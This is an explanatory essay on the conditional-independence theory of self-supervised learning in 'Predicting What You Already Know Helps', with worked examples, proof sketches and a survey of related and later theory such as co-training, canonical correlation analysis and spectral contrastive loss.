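# "Predicting What You Already Know Helps": the conditional-independence theory of self-supervised learning by Lee, Lei, Saunshi and Zhuo

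## The question the paper asks, and its setting

Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data. The trainer hides part of each example, such as a patch of a photograph, the colours of a picture or a word in a sentence, and has the model predict it from the rest. Researchers call this a pretext task because they usually use it to help with another problem, the downstream task, for which labels are scarce or expensive. The function that the model learns in the pretext task is called its representation. The trainer feeds the representation's outputs into a much simpler predictor and fits that predictor on the few labelled examples.

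By 2020 this recipe worked well on images and text, but the theory was less developed. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) offered a mathematical explanation for one common kind of pretext task. As the title suggests, the hidden part of each example is already in the data, so it is unclear why learning to predict it should help with anything else. The prediction can't add information, because a function computed from the visible part of an image carries no more information about the label than the visible part itself. Any gain has to come from arranging the information so that a simple method can find the label with few examples. Lee and colleagues asked what relation between the visible part, the hidden part and the label guarantees such an arrangement, and how to measure it.

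They motivate their answer with two examples. In the first, the downstream task is to sort photographs into deserts, forests and seas, and the pretext task is to predict the background colour. Someone who knows that a picture shows the sea can guess the colour fairly well, and the picture's other details improve the guess only a little. A good way to predict the colour is therefore to work out the scene, which is the downstream label, and then give the colour typical of it, even though the pretext training uses no labels.

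In the other, harder example, the pretext task is to fill in the front of a building from the rest of the photograph. Knowing only that it is a building is not nearly enough. Lee and colleagues point out that one would also need the architectural style, the location and the position of the windows. These quantities are unobserved, and the theory has to introduce them as latent variables.

### The two-step procedure

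X1 is the visible part of the input, X2 is the part the model predicts in the pretext task, and Y is the downstream label. In the colour example, X1 is the picture, X2 is its background colour and Y is the type of scene. All three are vectors. With k possible labels, Y has k entries, with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere, so "forest" might be (0, 1, 0) when there are three labels. The procedure has two steps.

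1. On unlabelled pairs (X1, X2), choose the function ψ that minimises the expected squared error E‖X2 − ψ(X1)‖².
2. Keep ψ fixed. On n2 labelled examples (X1, Y), fit a matrix W that minimises the squared error between Y and Wψ(X1).

The complicated function, in practice a neural network, is learned entirely in step 1, so the labels only have to determine a linear layer. Pretext tasks that minimise this squared error are called reconstruction tasks. The set-up simplifies what practitioners do, since they often take features from the middle of a network, give the downstream predictor the whole input instead of X1 alone, and keep adjusting ψ once they have labels. Lee and colleagues treat the first two variations in appendices and leave the last, fine-tuning, to future work.

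Everything that follows rests on an elementary fact about step 1: the best possible ψ is the conditional mean of X2 given X1, that is, the average of X2 over all the cases that share the same visible part. Call this average m(X1). For any candidate ψ,

E‖X2 − ψ(X1)‖² = E‖X2 − m(X1)‖² + E‖m(X1) − ψ(X1)‖².

The cross term is zero because, for each fixed value of X1, X2 − m(X1) averages to zero and m(X1) − ψ(X1) is constant. The first term on the right does not depend on ψ, and the second is zero exactly when ψ equals m.

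Suppose that among images with the same visible part, a hidden pixel has brightness 0 half the time and 100 the other half. A guess of 50 is always wrong, but its squared error is 2,500, whereas a guess of 0 or 100 is right half the time and has an average squared error of 5,000. The best reconstruction is therefore blurry and may not resemble any image in the data. It still contains some information about how probable each brightness is. If the pixel were 0 nine times in ten and 100 otherwise, the best guess would be 10.

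This idealised account assumes enough unlabelled data to find the minimum and a class of functions rich enough to contain m. If the trainer restricts ψ to, say, linear functions of some fixed features, then by the same equation step 1 yields the member of that class closest to m in mean square. Lee and colleagues first assume unlimited unlabelled data and then allow for an imperfectly learned ψ.

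### Conditional independence

Lee et al. propose conditional independence as the relation between X1, X2 and Y. X1 and X2 are conditionally independent given Y if, once Y is known, X1 gives no further information about X2. In symbols, P(X2 | X1, Y) = P(X2 | Y), written X1 ⊥ X2 | Y.

Anna and Ben are strangers who live in the same town, where it rains on half of all days. Each carries an umbrella with probability 0.8 on a rainy day and 0.1 on a dry day, regardless of what the other does. Someone who cannot see the weather can learn about Ben by looking at Anna, because Ben has an umbrella on about 72% of the days when Anna has one and about 23% of the days when she does not. Someone who can see that it is raining learns nothing more from Anna, because Ben then has an umbrella with probability 0.8 whether or not she has one. The weather accounts for all of the dependence between the two umbrellas.

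Suppose Anna's umbrella is X1, Ben's is X2 and the weather is Y, and the pretext task is to predict Ben's umbrella from Anna's. Anna's umbrella helps only as a clue to the weather, so anyone who does the task well has estimated the weather along the way, without seeing a weather report. This is the mechanism Lee and colleagues have in mind.

X1 and X2 must also be dependent when the label is not given. If they were fully independent, with no weather linking them, the conditional mean of X2 would be the same for every X1, and step 1 would produce a constant that is useless for any downstream task. The assumption is that the two parts of the data are related, but only through the label.

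Exact conditional independence is a strong assumption. Lee and colleagues write that real data rarely satisfy it, and they use it mainly to get clean results before weakening it. In the sea example, a grey picture of a stormy sea probably contains some information about the colour of the water beyond the fact that it is the sea.

### What counts as helping

To prove that predicting what you already know helps, we need a standard of comparison. The natural one is the best predictor of Y from X1, with no limit on its complexity. By the argument above, this predictor is also a conditional mean, f\*(X1) = E[Y | X1]. Since Y is a list of zeros and a single one, the entries of f\* are the probabilities of the k labels given X1, known as the posterior.

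The approximation error of a representation is the distance that remains between f\* and the best linear layer on top of ψ, even with unlimited labels:

e_apx(ψ) = min over W of E‖f\*(X1) − Wψ(X1)‖².

Training on only n2 labelled examples gives a different matrix, Ŵ, whose excess risk is E‖f\*(X1) − Ŵψ(X1)‖². It is called "excess" because it leaves out the randomness in Y that no predictor based on X1 could remove. Excess risk is the sum of the approximation error and the estimation error, which comes from fitting the layer on a finite sample. The sum is exact for squared error, for the same reason that the cross term vanished before. Labelled sample complexity is the number of labelled examples needed to bring the excess risk below a chosen level. Unlabelled examples do not count towards it because they are easy to obtain.

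It is easy to make either error small on its own. A representation that gives the same output for every image leaves almost nothing to estimate, so a few labels are enough, but the resulting predictor cannot distinguish a desert from a sea. One could instead skip the pretext task and fit the linear layer to the raw pixels, of which a 128 by 128 grey picture has 16,384. The estimation error of linear regression is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of labelled examples, so this would require tens of thousands of labelled pictures. Even then the approximation error may be large, because there is no reason for the label "sea" to be a weighted sum of brightness values.

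More flexible methods have the same trade-off. Kernel methods, which fit a linear function on a very large fixed set of features, can approximate almost any f\*, but Lee and colleagues think they need too many labels for many problems. A neural network trained from scratch on the labelled data can learn good features, but it needs many labels to do so. A representation would help if it could be obtained without labels, f\* were close to a linear function of it, and a few labels were enough to fit that function.

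Under exact conditional independence and one further condition on X2, the ideal ψ has zero approximation error, and the number of labelled examples it requires grows with k, the number of possible labels (3 for deserts, forests and seas), up to logarithmic factors. How many fewer labelled examples this is depends on the alternative. The fairest comparison is with training the same network on labels alone, where the number required grows with the complexity of the whole class of functions the network can represent.

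### Where the assumption came from

Conditional independence given the label had already been used more than twenty years earlier to explain why unlabelled data help. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to classify university web pages, for instance to find faculty home pages. Each page has two descriptions, or views: the words on the page and the words in links to it. From a few labelled pages, a learner might find that "my advisor" in a link is a weak sign of a faculty page. It can then treat all unlabelled pages with such links as probable faculty pages and train a second classifier on the words they contain. The second classifier can in turn label pages for training the first.

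Independence makes this exchange safe. If the wording of links is unrelated to the wording of pages within each type of page, the faculty pages found through "my advisor" are a fair sample of all faculty pages, and the mistakes among them behave like random noise. Blum and Mitchell proved that under this condition unlabelled data alone can raise a weak initial predictor to any desired accuracy, as long as the classification problem is learnable with random errors in the labels. They found the assumption somewhat plausible, since different people write the page and the link. They also conceded that the theorem could count as evidence against the assumption, presumably because such a strong conclusion is hard to believe for real web pages.

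Later work split over whether to keep the assumption. Ando and Zhang (2007), in *Two-view Feature Generation Model for Semi-supervised Learning*, kept the two-view model and proved that the optimal predictor is a linear combination of a few features built from unlabelled data. This is very close in form to the result Lee and colleagues later proved for reconstruction. Kakade and Foster (2007), in *Multi-View Regression via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, called conditional independence "overly-stringent" and replaced it with redundancy, the assumption that the best linear predictor from either view has an error within ε of the best from both views together. Their method, canonical correlation analysis, uses unlabelled data to find matched directions in the two views, with correlations λ1, λ2 and so on. The labelled regression then gives less weight to directions with a low correlation. Its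 expected error exceeds that of the best linear predictor on the same view by at most 4ε + (λ1² + λ2² + …)/n, where n is the number of labelled examples. The sum of squared correlations replaces the number of input dimensions and may be far smaller.

Foster, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *Multi-View Dimensionality Reduction via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, analysed the two assumptions separately. They also weakened conditional independence, in response to the common complaint that a label with few values cannot explain everything two views share. They required only that the views and the label be uncorrelated given some hidden state, which may contain much more information than the label. The latent variables in the building example play a similar role.

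The most direct predecessor, *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019), which Saunshi also co-wrote, studied a different kind of self-supervised learning. Contrastive learning trains a representation f to give similar outputs for related inputs, such as neighbouring frames of a video, and dissimilar outputs for unrelated ones. The paper modelled a related pair as two independent draws from the same hidden class, which makes them conditionally independent given the class. The unrelated input comes from a class chosen independently. Training pushes f to give an input x an output whose inner product is larger with the output for its related input than with the output for the unrelated one.

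Because the partner is an independent draw from the class, one can average over it while holding x fixed. For the convex losses that Arora and colleagues consider, replacing the partner and the supposedly unrelated input with their class averages cannot raise the loss, and the result is the loss of a linear classifier built from those averages. If L is the contrastive loss and τ is the chance that two randomly picked classes coincide, the average loss on two-class downstream tasks is at most (L − τ)/(1 − τ), plus a term that shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows. τ is subtracted because the supposedly unrelated input sometimes belongs to the same class as x, and training then pushes apart inputs that it should keep together.

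Lee and colleagues adopted the conditional-independence assumption but analysed plain reconstruction, which uses a squared error and no unrelated inputs. They also allowed the independence to be approximate, which they say the 2019 analysis could not handle.

### Publication history

Lee and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 3 August 2020. It appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2021, a major machine-learning conference held from 6 to 14 December. The conference version adds a worked example on topic models, a standard statistical model of text. A revised preprint of 14 November 2021 also has a section on a nonlinear form of canonical correlation analysis. In this variant, the model learns a function of X1 and a function of X2 together so that their outputs agree, instead of predicting X2 itself. A constraint prevents both functions from becoming constant. Lee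 and colleagues prove guarantees for this variant similar to those for reconstruction, and connect it to SimSiam, a popular method that trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image without contrasting them with unrelated images.

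## Exact conditional independence: why the label can be read off linearly

With unlimited unlabelled data, the pretext task yields the average of X2 over all cases that share the same visible part. Lee and colleagues call this ideal representation ψ\*. Their first result, Lemma 3.1, shows that if conditional independence holds exactly and X2 meets a condition explained below, a linear layer on ψ\* reproduces the posterior f\* exactly, however complicated f\* is as a function of the image.

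### The proof

Fix a visible part x1 and split the average by label:

ψ\*(x1) = E[X2 | x1]

= sum over y of P(y | x1) · E[X2 | x1, y]

= sum over y of P(y | x1) · E[X2 | y].

The second line is the law of total expectation: an overall average equals the sum of the averages within each label, each weighted by the label's probability. The third line uses conditional independence. Once the label is known, x1 gives no further information about X2, so it drops out of the inner average. This is the only step that uses the assumption, and it requires only that the mean of X2 within each class not depend on X1. The spread of X2 within a class may still depend on X1.

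In the last line only the probabilities depend on the image. The class means E[X2 | y] are fixed vectors, one per label. Stack them as the rows of a matrix A, with k rows and as many columns as X2 has entries (call this number d2). Then

ψ\*(x1) = Aᵀf\*(x1).

The ideal representation is therefore the posterior multiplied by a fixed matrix. A linear layer can undo the multiplication if A has rank k, meaning no class mean is a weighted sum of the others. Then AAᵀ is invertible, and the matrix W\* = (AAᵀ)⁻¹A gives W\*ψ\*(x1) = f\*(x1) for every x1.

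The rank condition requires X2 to have at least k entries, and Lee and colleagues assume slightly more, k < d2. They also allow each class to have a numerical value instead of a one-hot label. The expected value given x1 is then a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities, so it is also linear in ψ\*. They suggest handling regression this way, by treating a continuous label as a set of discrete values.

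### An example with colours

Suppose there are two classes, desert and sea, and X2 is the average background colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. Deserts have the mean colour (0.9, 0.7, 0.4) and seas (0.1, 0.3, 0.8). For an ambiguous image that is a desert with probability 0.75, the best prediction of the colour is

0.75 · (0.9, 0.7, 0.4) + 0.25 · (0.1, 0.3, 0.8) = (0.70, 0.60, 0.50).

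The weights (20/17, 0, −5/34) give 1 on the desert colour and 0 on the sea colour, so they recover the probability of desert from the predicted colour: 0.70 · 20/17 − 0.50 · 5/34 = 0.75. They work for every other image too, because every prediction is a mixture of the same two colours. Linear regression on labelled images finds such weights without being given the mean colours.

If we add a third class, city streets, with mean colour (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), halfway between desert and sea, then A has three rows but only rank 2. An image that is certainly a city street gives ψ\* = (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), and so does an image that is desert or sea with equal probability. No function of ψ\*, linear or otherwise, can tell these two apart. The visible part may contain enough information to distinguish them, but predicting the average colour doesn't require the model to keep the distinction.

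A also causes problems in practice when it only barely has full rank. If the mean colour of city streets is (0.5, 0.5, 0.61), A has rank 3. The lemma as stated still excludes this case, because it assumes k < d2 and here both are 3, but its proof needs only the rank, so the result holds. The weights that return the probability of a city street are then (220, −340, 100), and an error of only 0.001 in the predicted green changes the estimate by 0.34. Such large weights would not matter with a perfect ψ\*, but they amplify the errors of a learned one.

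### Two Gaussian clusters

Lee and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a label Y that is either 1 or −1. Given the label, X1 and X2 are independent Gaussian vectors with means Yμ1 and Yμ2 and unit variance in every direction. If both labels are equally common, the odds of Y = 1 against Y = −1 given x1 are exp(2μ1·x1), and the best predictor of Y works out as

E[Y | x1] = P(Y = 1 | x1) − P(Y = −1 | x1) = tanh(μ1·x1).

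This is an S-shaped function of x1. It rises from 0 to 0.76 as μ1·x1 goes from 0 to 1, but only from 0.76 to 0.96 as μ1·x1 goes from 1 to 2, so no linear function of x1 can match it. The ideal representation is ψ\*(x1) = tanh(μ1·x1) μ2. It already includes the nonlinearity, so the linear map μ2·ψ\*(x1)/‖μ2‖² recovers tanh(μ1·x1) exactly.

The example also shows that ψ\* can be a better input for a linear layer than X2, even though the model learned ψ\* only by predicting X2. The best predictor of Y from X2 is tanh(μ2·x2), which is nonlinear. X2 also varies randomly in every direction, whereas ψ\* always lies on the line segment between −μ2 and μ2, because the variation within a class can't be predicted from X1 and averages out.

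Lemma 3.1 does not cover this example, because there are two labels but the class means are μ2 and −μ2, so A has rank 1. The ±1 label is still recoverable because it requires less than the full posterior. It requires only a vector w with w·μ2 = 1 and w·(−μ2) = −1, and w = μ2/‖μ2‖² satisfies both equations. In general, a linear layer can recover the expected value of a numerical label whenever there is a vector w whose dot product with each class mean equals that class's value. In the colour example with city streets halfway between desert and sea, a linear layer can therefore recover P(desert) − P(sea), but not the three separate probabilities.

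The same point affects the assumption, which Lee and colleagues make "in most cases", that all variables have mean zero. If X2 has mean zero, the class means, weighted by class frequency, sum to zero, so A has rank at most k − 1 and the lemma's condition fails. The remedy is to leave X2 uncentred or to let the linear layer add a constant. In the Gaussian example, a constant is enough to recover both probabilities, since P(Y = 1 | x1) is one half plus half of the recovered E[Y | x1]. A constant does not help with the city streets, because their mean colour is a weighted average of the other two classes' mean colours.

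### How many labels the linear layer needs

Zero approximation error concerns unlimited labels. For n2 labelled examples, Theorem 3.2 bounds the excess risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of order

σ²k(1 + log(k/δ))/n2,

where σ² measures the randomness left in the label once X1 is known. Lee and colleagues state the bound in the shorter form Õ(kσ²/n2), in which the tilde hides the logarithm. The small 2 after this expression in the preprint is a footnote mark and not a square. In the conference version by Lee and colleagues the same mark is a 3.

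The number d2 is absent from the bound, although the linear layer has a weight for every entry of ψ\* and every label. If X2 is a hidden patch of 64 by 64 grey pixels, that means 4,096 weights per label. The proof explains why this does no harm:

1. The fitted matrix Ŵ has the smallest squared error on the labelled examples, so its error there is no larger than that of W\*, which reproduces f\* exactly and leaves only the noise in the labels.
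2. Rearranging this inequality shows that the predictions of Ŵ and W\* can differ only as far as the noise lies in the space of predictions that a linear layer on ψ\* can make.
3. Every output of ψ\* is a mixture of the same k class means, so for each label this space has at most k dimensions, whatever the size of d2.
4. Noise projected onto k dimensions has a squared length of about σ²k, up to the logarithm. Dividing by n2 gives the average squared error per example.

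The last step extends the result from the labelled examples to new ones. It requires n2 to be much larger than ρ⁴(k + log(1/δ)), where ρ limits how often ψ\* takes extreme values after rescaling. Any bounded representation has such a ρ.

Suppose every image in the two colour classes is as ambiguous as the one above. The randomness in the label is then σ² = 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, an excess risk of 0.01 requires roughly 2 · 0.375/0.01 = 75 labelled images, whether the model predicts three colour values or 4,096 pixels. If the images were less ambiguous, σ² would be smaller and fewer labels would be needed.

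The complexity of the network that computes ψ\* does not appear in the bound either, because the theorem assumes that unlabelled data have already determined it. This is the basis for the claim that self-supervised learning saves labels. The size of the saving is less certain than the bound, because Lee and colleagues compare their result with standard guarantees for supervised learning. These are usually upper limits on the error, and a network trained on labels alone may do much better than its guarantee. The theorem proves that about k labels, up to the other factors, are enough after an ideal pretext task, but it doesn't prove how many are necessary without one.

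### Fixed features

In a simpler case, ψ must be a linear function of a fixed list of D1 features of the visible part, φ1(x1). Step 1 is then ordinary linear regression of X2 on these features. A linear layer on top of ψ\* is still linear in φ1, so ψ\* can't have a lower approximation error than φ1. Under conditional independence and the rank condition, the two errors are equal (Lemma 3.4).

The same reasoning applies when step 1 is restricted to linear functions of φ1. It then finds the one closest to the conditional mean, Aᵀf\*. Since A is fixed, this is Aᵀ times the linear function of φ1 closest to f\*. Undoing A therefore gives the best linear predictor of the label from φ1.

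Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed. Theorem 3.5 bounds the excess risk by the approximation error of φ1 plus a term of order kσ²/n2, again up to logarithms. Regression on the features themselves would have D1 in place of k, a large difference with 10,000 features and 3 classes. Pretraining on unlabelled data has already found the 3 combinations of features that matter, so labels are needed only to fit those. The theorem also assumes that the part of f\* the features cannot express is never too large where the features take extreme values.

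Pretraining does not improve poor features. With raw pixels as features, for example, regression on ψ\* has the same approximation error as regression on the pixels. Only a flexible class of functions, such as a neural network, gives both benefits.

### Keeping the encoder instead of the reconstruction

The lemma is about the reconstruction of X2, but practitioners usually don't use the reconstruction for the downstream task. They train an encoder E, which turns X1 into a code, together with a decoder D, which predicts X2 from the code. They then discard D and use E(X1) for the downstream task. A common example is the masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden patches of an image. The survey *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes an encoder of, say, 24 layers that processes only the visible quarter of the patches, and a narrower 8-layer decoder that practitioners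 discard after pretraining. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) describes the same practice.

If the decoder were a single linear layer, the lemma would also apply to the code E(X1), because any linear function of the reconstruction D(E(X1)) would also be a linear function of E(X1). But the decoder has 8 nonlinear layers, so the posterior could be linear in the reconstruction without being linear in the code.

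Lee and colleagues reply that there is some freedom in choosing the pretext target. If X1 is independent of X2 given the label, it is also independent of h(X2) given the label, for any fixed function h. If h is the inverse of the trained decoder, then h(X2) is the code from which the decoder would produce X2, and one can regard the encoder as predicting this code. The theory applies with this code as the target, and the learned representation is then E(X1), which is what practitioners keep.

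However, the encoder was trained to reconstruct X2 and may be worse at predicting the code. To bound the error in predicting the code, Lee and colleagues assume that the inverse decoder is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that outputs a distance r apart come from codes at most Lr apart. If the average squared reconstruction error is at most ε, the average squared error in predicting the code is then at most L²ε.

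Invertibility is hard to satisfy because a decoder that turns a short code into thousands of pixels can produce only a small part of all possible patches. The inverse is undefined for a real patch outside that part. The class means of the new target must also satisfy the rank condition, which the rank condition for X2 does not guarantee.

The bound is also loose, because ε is the whole reconstruction error, including the part that no predictor could avoid. In the earlier example of a hidden pixel that is 0 or 100 with equal probability, the best guess is 50, which has a squared error of 2,500. Even with a decoder that changes nothing (L = 1), the argument guarantees only that the representation is within a squared distance of 2,500 of the ideal one, although the two are identical.

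*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) trained masked autoencoders of different sizes on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. Larger encoders and decoders reduced the reconstruction error, but the error was a poor indicator of how well the representation did on the downstream task. This doesn't contradict an upper bound, but it suggests that a bound based on ε misses most of what makes one encoder better than another.

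### When the label does not explain everything

Lee and colleagues expect the assumption of exact conditional independence to fail in real data, and the colour example shows what then goes wrong. Suppose a stormy sea has a greyer mean colour, (0.3, 0.4, 0.6), and the storm is visible in X1. For an image that certainly shows a stormy sea, the best prediction is this grey, and the earlier weights (20/17, 0, −5/34) turn it into a 26% probability of desert.

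The weights (7, −9, 2.5) avoid the mistake, giving 1 for the desert colour and 0 for both the stormy sea and the average sea. But the representation now varies in three directions instead of two, so the linear layer has more to learn from the labels. The larger weights also magnify any error in ψ.

For jointly Gaussian variables, Lee and colleagues write the ideal representation in general as Cx1 + Bf\*(x1), where C and B are fixed matrices and f\*(x1) is the best predictor of the label. C is zero under conditional independence. Otherwise, Cx1 adds other information from x1 that helps to predict X2.

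Teng, Huang and He (2021) describe how many labels are needed in the same Gaussian setting in *Can Pretext-Based Self-Supervised Learning Be Boosted by Downstream Data?* Up to logarithmic factors, the number is on the order of the label's dimension if conditional independence holds, and on the order of X2's dimension if it doesn't. Predicting the label directly from X1 requires a number on the order of X1's dimension, which they assume is at least as large as X2's.

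Teng and colleagues also asked whether some of the labelled data could be used to make the assumption hold. The method is to learn a function of X1 that removes whatever X1 shares with X2 beyond the label, then run the pretext task on the function's output. They proved that this can fail even with unlimited unlabelled data. If the number of labelled examples used to learn the function is small compared with the dimension of its output, there are distributions for which training always yields a function that either leaves some of the unwanted dependence or loses information about the label. When the output is high-dimensional, this step can therefore need so many labelled examples that it cancels the saving it was meant to make possible.

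## What later theory of pretraining kept and rejected

The main theorem of Lee and colleagues assumes only approximate conditional independence, in which the label and some latent variables explain most of the dependence between X1 and X2 instead of all of it. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess risk is then at most of order

σ²d2/n2 + (ε_CI² + ε_pre²)/β².

Here ε_CI² measures how much of the best reconstruction depends on X1 other than through the label and latent variables. ε_pre² is the mean squared distance between the learned representation and the ideal one. β is small when X2 is only weakly correlated with the label and latent variables. Much of the later criticism concerns data for which ε_CI² or ε_pre² is large, or β is small.

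### Two altered copies of one image

Many popular methods train on pairs of augmentations, which are randomly cropped, recoloured or blurred copies of one photograph. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, objected that such copies stay strongly correlated even when the label is known. Two crops of one bulldog photograph may share the dog's coat, the lighting and the sofa behind it. The copies are independent given the original photograph, but using the photograph as the latent variable would require a separate value for every possible photograph, which is far too many for the theory to be useful.

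Reconstruction does badly on such pairs. If X2 is a slightly noisier copy of X1, the best prediction of X2 is nearly X1, so a linear layer on that prediction does about as well as one on the raw pixels. HaoChen and colleagues attribute the failure to β, because the label need not be linearly correlated with raw pixels. They add in a footnote that a different choice of X2 would probably fix it. In the examples that motivated the theory, X2 is a colour or a hidden region rather than a second copy.

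HaoChen and colleagues instead propose a graph with a vertex for every augmented image that could occur, whether or not it is in the training set. The weight of the edge between two vertices is the probability that a random photograph, augmented twice, produces that pair. Two very different images of bulldogs may share no edge, but a chain of intermediate bulldog images connects them. Almost no edges connect images of bulldogs to images of cats.

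The conductance of a set of vertices is the share of its total edge weight that leads out of the set. If the edges weigh 0.5 in total and 0.01 of that leads out, the conductance is 0.02. The theorem makes two assumptions about the graph:

1. Some classifier can tell the label from an augmented image with an error of at most α, so few edges join different classes.
2. There are at most m clusters. However one divides the graph into m + 1 parts, at least one part has a conductance of c or more.

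There may be more clusters than labels, for instance one for each breed of dog. If the representation has more than 2m outputs, the best linear classifier on it has an error of at most order α/c², up to logarithms. To learn this representation f, one minimises

−2E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where x and x⁺ are augmentations of the same photograph and x⁻ comes from an independently drawn one. The minimiser amounts to the leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalised adjacency matrix. When the clusters are well separated, these eigenvectors follow the clusters, so a linear classifier can tell them apart. On standard image benchmarks, the learned features matched or beat several strong contrastive and related methods.

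Conditional independence still plays a part in this account. In a random walk over augmented images, each step moves from the current image to another augmentation of a photograph that could have produced it. Earlier theories required the image reached after one step to be related to the starting image only through the label or a simple latent variable. HaoChen and colleagues explain that their assumption roughly means a longer walk meets this condition before it enters another class.

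### Learning what to predict

Lee and colleagues responded in their revised preprint with the nonlinear form of canonical correlation analysis. Each of its two learned functions, ψ(X1) and η(X2), has k outputs, which must have mean zero and unit variance and be uncorrelated with one another. Training minimises E‖ψ(X1) − η(X2)‖². Since the constraint fixes E‖ψ‖² and E‖η‖² at k, this equals

2k − 2E[ψ(X1)·η(X2)],

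and training therefore finds the k pairs of functions with the highest correlations. The correlation of the i-th pair, λi, is called the i-th maximal correlation.

In the umbrella example, each view has two values, so there is only one pair of functions to find. Its correlation is 0.49, and λ2 is zero. More generally, if a label with k possible values explains all the dependence between the views, at most k − 1 correlations are above zero, so λk = 0. A positive λk therefore indicates dependence that no variable with k values could explain.

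Suppose that for each view alone there is a classifier with an error of at most α. Lee and colleagues prove that the excess risk is then at most of order

α/(1 − λk) + σ²k/n2,

again up to logarithms. This asks much less of the dependence than the original theorem does, because λk only has to stay away from 1. In exchange, each view must nearly determine the label. That is plausible for two crops of a bulldog but less so for a background colour, since grey could be a stormy sea or a forest in fog.

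Lee and colleagues credit the idea for this bound to the graph analysis, and the two are closely related. When both views are augmentations made in the same way, the maximal correlations are exactly the eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix after the first. A version of Cheeger's inequality, a standard result on graphs, shows that if the clusters are well connected, the 2m-th eigenvalue is below 1 by at least order c²/log m. The new result gives a similar guarantee without using unrelated images.

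The theorem has two weaknesses. First, it covers a close relative of SimSiam, the method it was meant to explain. SimSiam has no constraint on its outputs and instead avoids constant outputs by treating the output for one copy as fixed while it adjusts the other. Second, the constants are large. One step of the proof bounds an error by 16α/(1 − λk²), which is 0.84 for α = 0.01 and λk = 0.9, while a predictor that outputs zero for every label has an error of at most 1. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying suitable data than for predicting accuracy.

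### Views that repeat each other

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, worked at the same time as Lee and colleagues but started from a different assumption. They extended Kakade and Foster's redundancy condition from linear predictors to arbitrary ones. Let ε1 be the mean squared difference between the best prediction of Y from X1 alone and the best prediction from both views, and define ε2 in the same way for X2. The views are redundant if ε1 and ε2 are both small. Neither view has to determine the label. If annotators mislabel one photograph in ten at random, ε1 and ε2 can still be zero, because a second view doesn't help predict the mistakes.

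Redundancy makes a roundabout strategy work: infer X2 from X1, then predict Y from the inferred X2 alone. Formally, the prediction is μ(x1) = E[E[Y | X2] | X1 = x1]. Tosh and colleagues prove that its mean squared distance from the best prediction based on both views is at most (√ε1 + √ε2)². The argument is short:

1. The prediction from X2 differs from the joint prediction by ε2 in mean square. Averaging both over X2, with X1 held fixed, cannot increase the difference.
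2. After this averaging, the joint prediction becomes E[Y | X1], which differs from the original joint prediction by ε1.

Neither step uses conditional independence. To turn μ into a linear function of a representation, Tosh and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones. The best such classifier determines the ratio r(x1, x2) = p(x1, x2)/(p(x1)p(x2)), and μ(x1) is the average of r(x1, x2)·E[Y | X2 = x2] over randomly drawn x2. An average over M sampled values of X2, called landmarks, approximates μ by a weighted sum of M ratios, with weights that don't depend on x1. A linear layer on those ratios is then nearly optimal, with an extra error of order 1/M.

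If the views are nearly copies, M must be enormous, because r(x1, x2) is close to zero for almost every landmark. Tosh and colleagues show that a representation can be small if some hidden variable with few values makes the views conditionally independent, since it then needs no more outputs than the variable has values. So although redundancy guarantees accurate prediction, this argument for a short representation still relies on conditional independence.

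Lee and colleagues compare the two assumptions in an appendix. In their main theorem, the hidden variable that explains the dependence between X1 and X2 includes the label by definition. In the appendix it need not, and the bound gains a term for any information X1 has about the label beyond this variable. Redundancy keeps that term small, because X1 can add little if X2 is almost enough to predict the label and X1 is independent of X2 given the hidden variable.

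The comparison still assumes exact conditional independence given the hidden variable, so redundancy replaces only the assumption that ties the label to that variable. The comparison also requires the label to be nearly certain given both views, which redundancy alone does not require. If annotators flip a 0–1 label 10% of the time, the appendix bound gains a term of order 0.09, but the guarantee for μ is unaffected.

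### Using labels to remove the dependence

Teng and colleagues used labelled data to try to make the conditional-independence assumption hold. They trained a function of X1 so that a linear layer on its output would predict the label well and X2 badly. For some distributions, this removes exactly the unwanted dependence, given unlimited data and a suitable weight on predicting X2 badly.

When a linear layer has more inputs than there are labelled examples, it can usually fit the labels perfectly, even if its inputs are noise. The first aim is then easily met, and the second favours a function that has discarded everything about X2, including what X2 shares with the label. A second theorem by Teng and colleagues replaces the number of outputs with a measure of how well the class of functions can fit noise. For a two-layer network, this measure is at least a quarter of the number of neurons,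 so a larger network needs more labels.

They also tried the method on CIFAR-10, with image rotation as the pretext task. Ordinary self-supervised learning reached 74% accuracy. The altered procedure stayed between 42% and 45%, whether it used 1,000 or 15,000 labelled images for the removal step. Doubling the size of the network raised the ordinary method's accuracy to 78% and lowered the altered procedure's from 44% to 39%.

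These figures are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. The altered procedure scored 44% even when the weight on the second aim was only 0.001, so most of the accuracy loss probably has another cause, such as freezing the early layers after training them on labels. The theorems are also about worst cases, and they leave open whether some other use of labels could help. They do suggest that choosing a better X2 in advance is safer than repairing a poor one afterwards.

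### Detail that does not help with the label

A model reduces squared pixel error most by reconstructing whatever varies most. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested whether the same information is most useful for classification. They split the images of TinyImagenet, a reduced version of a standard photograph collection, into directions of high and low pixel variance. A network trained on the highest-variance directions, which explain 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy. One trained on the lowest-variance directions, which explain 20%, reached 55%. Autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and those more useful for classification much later.

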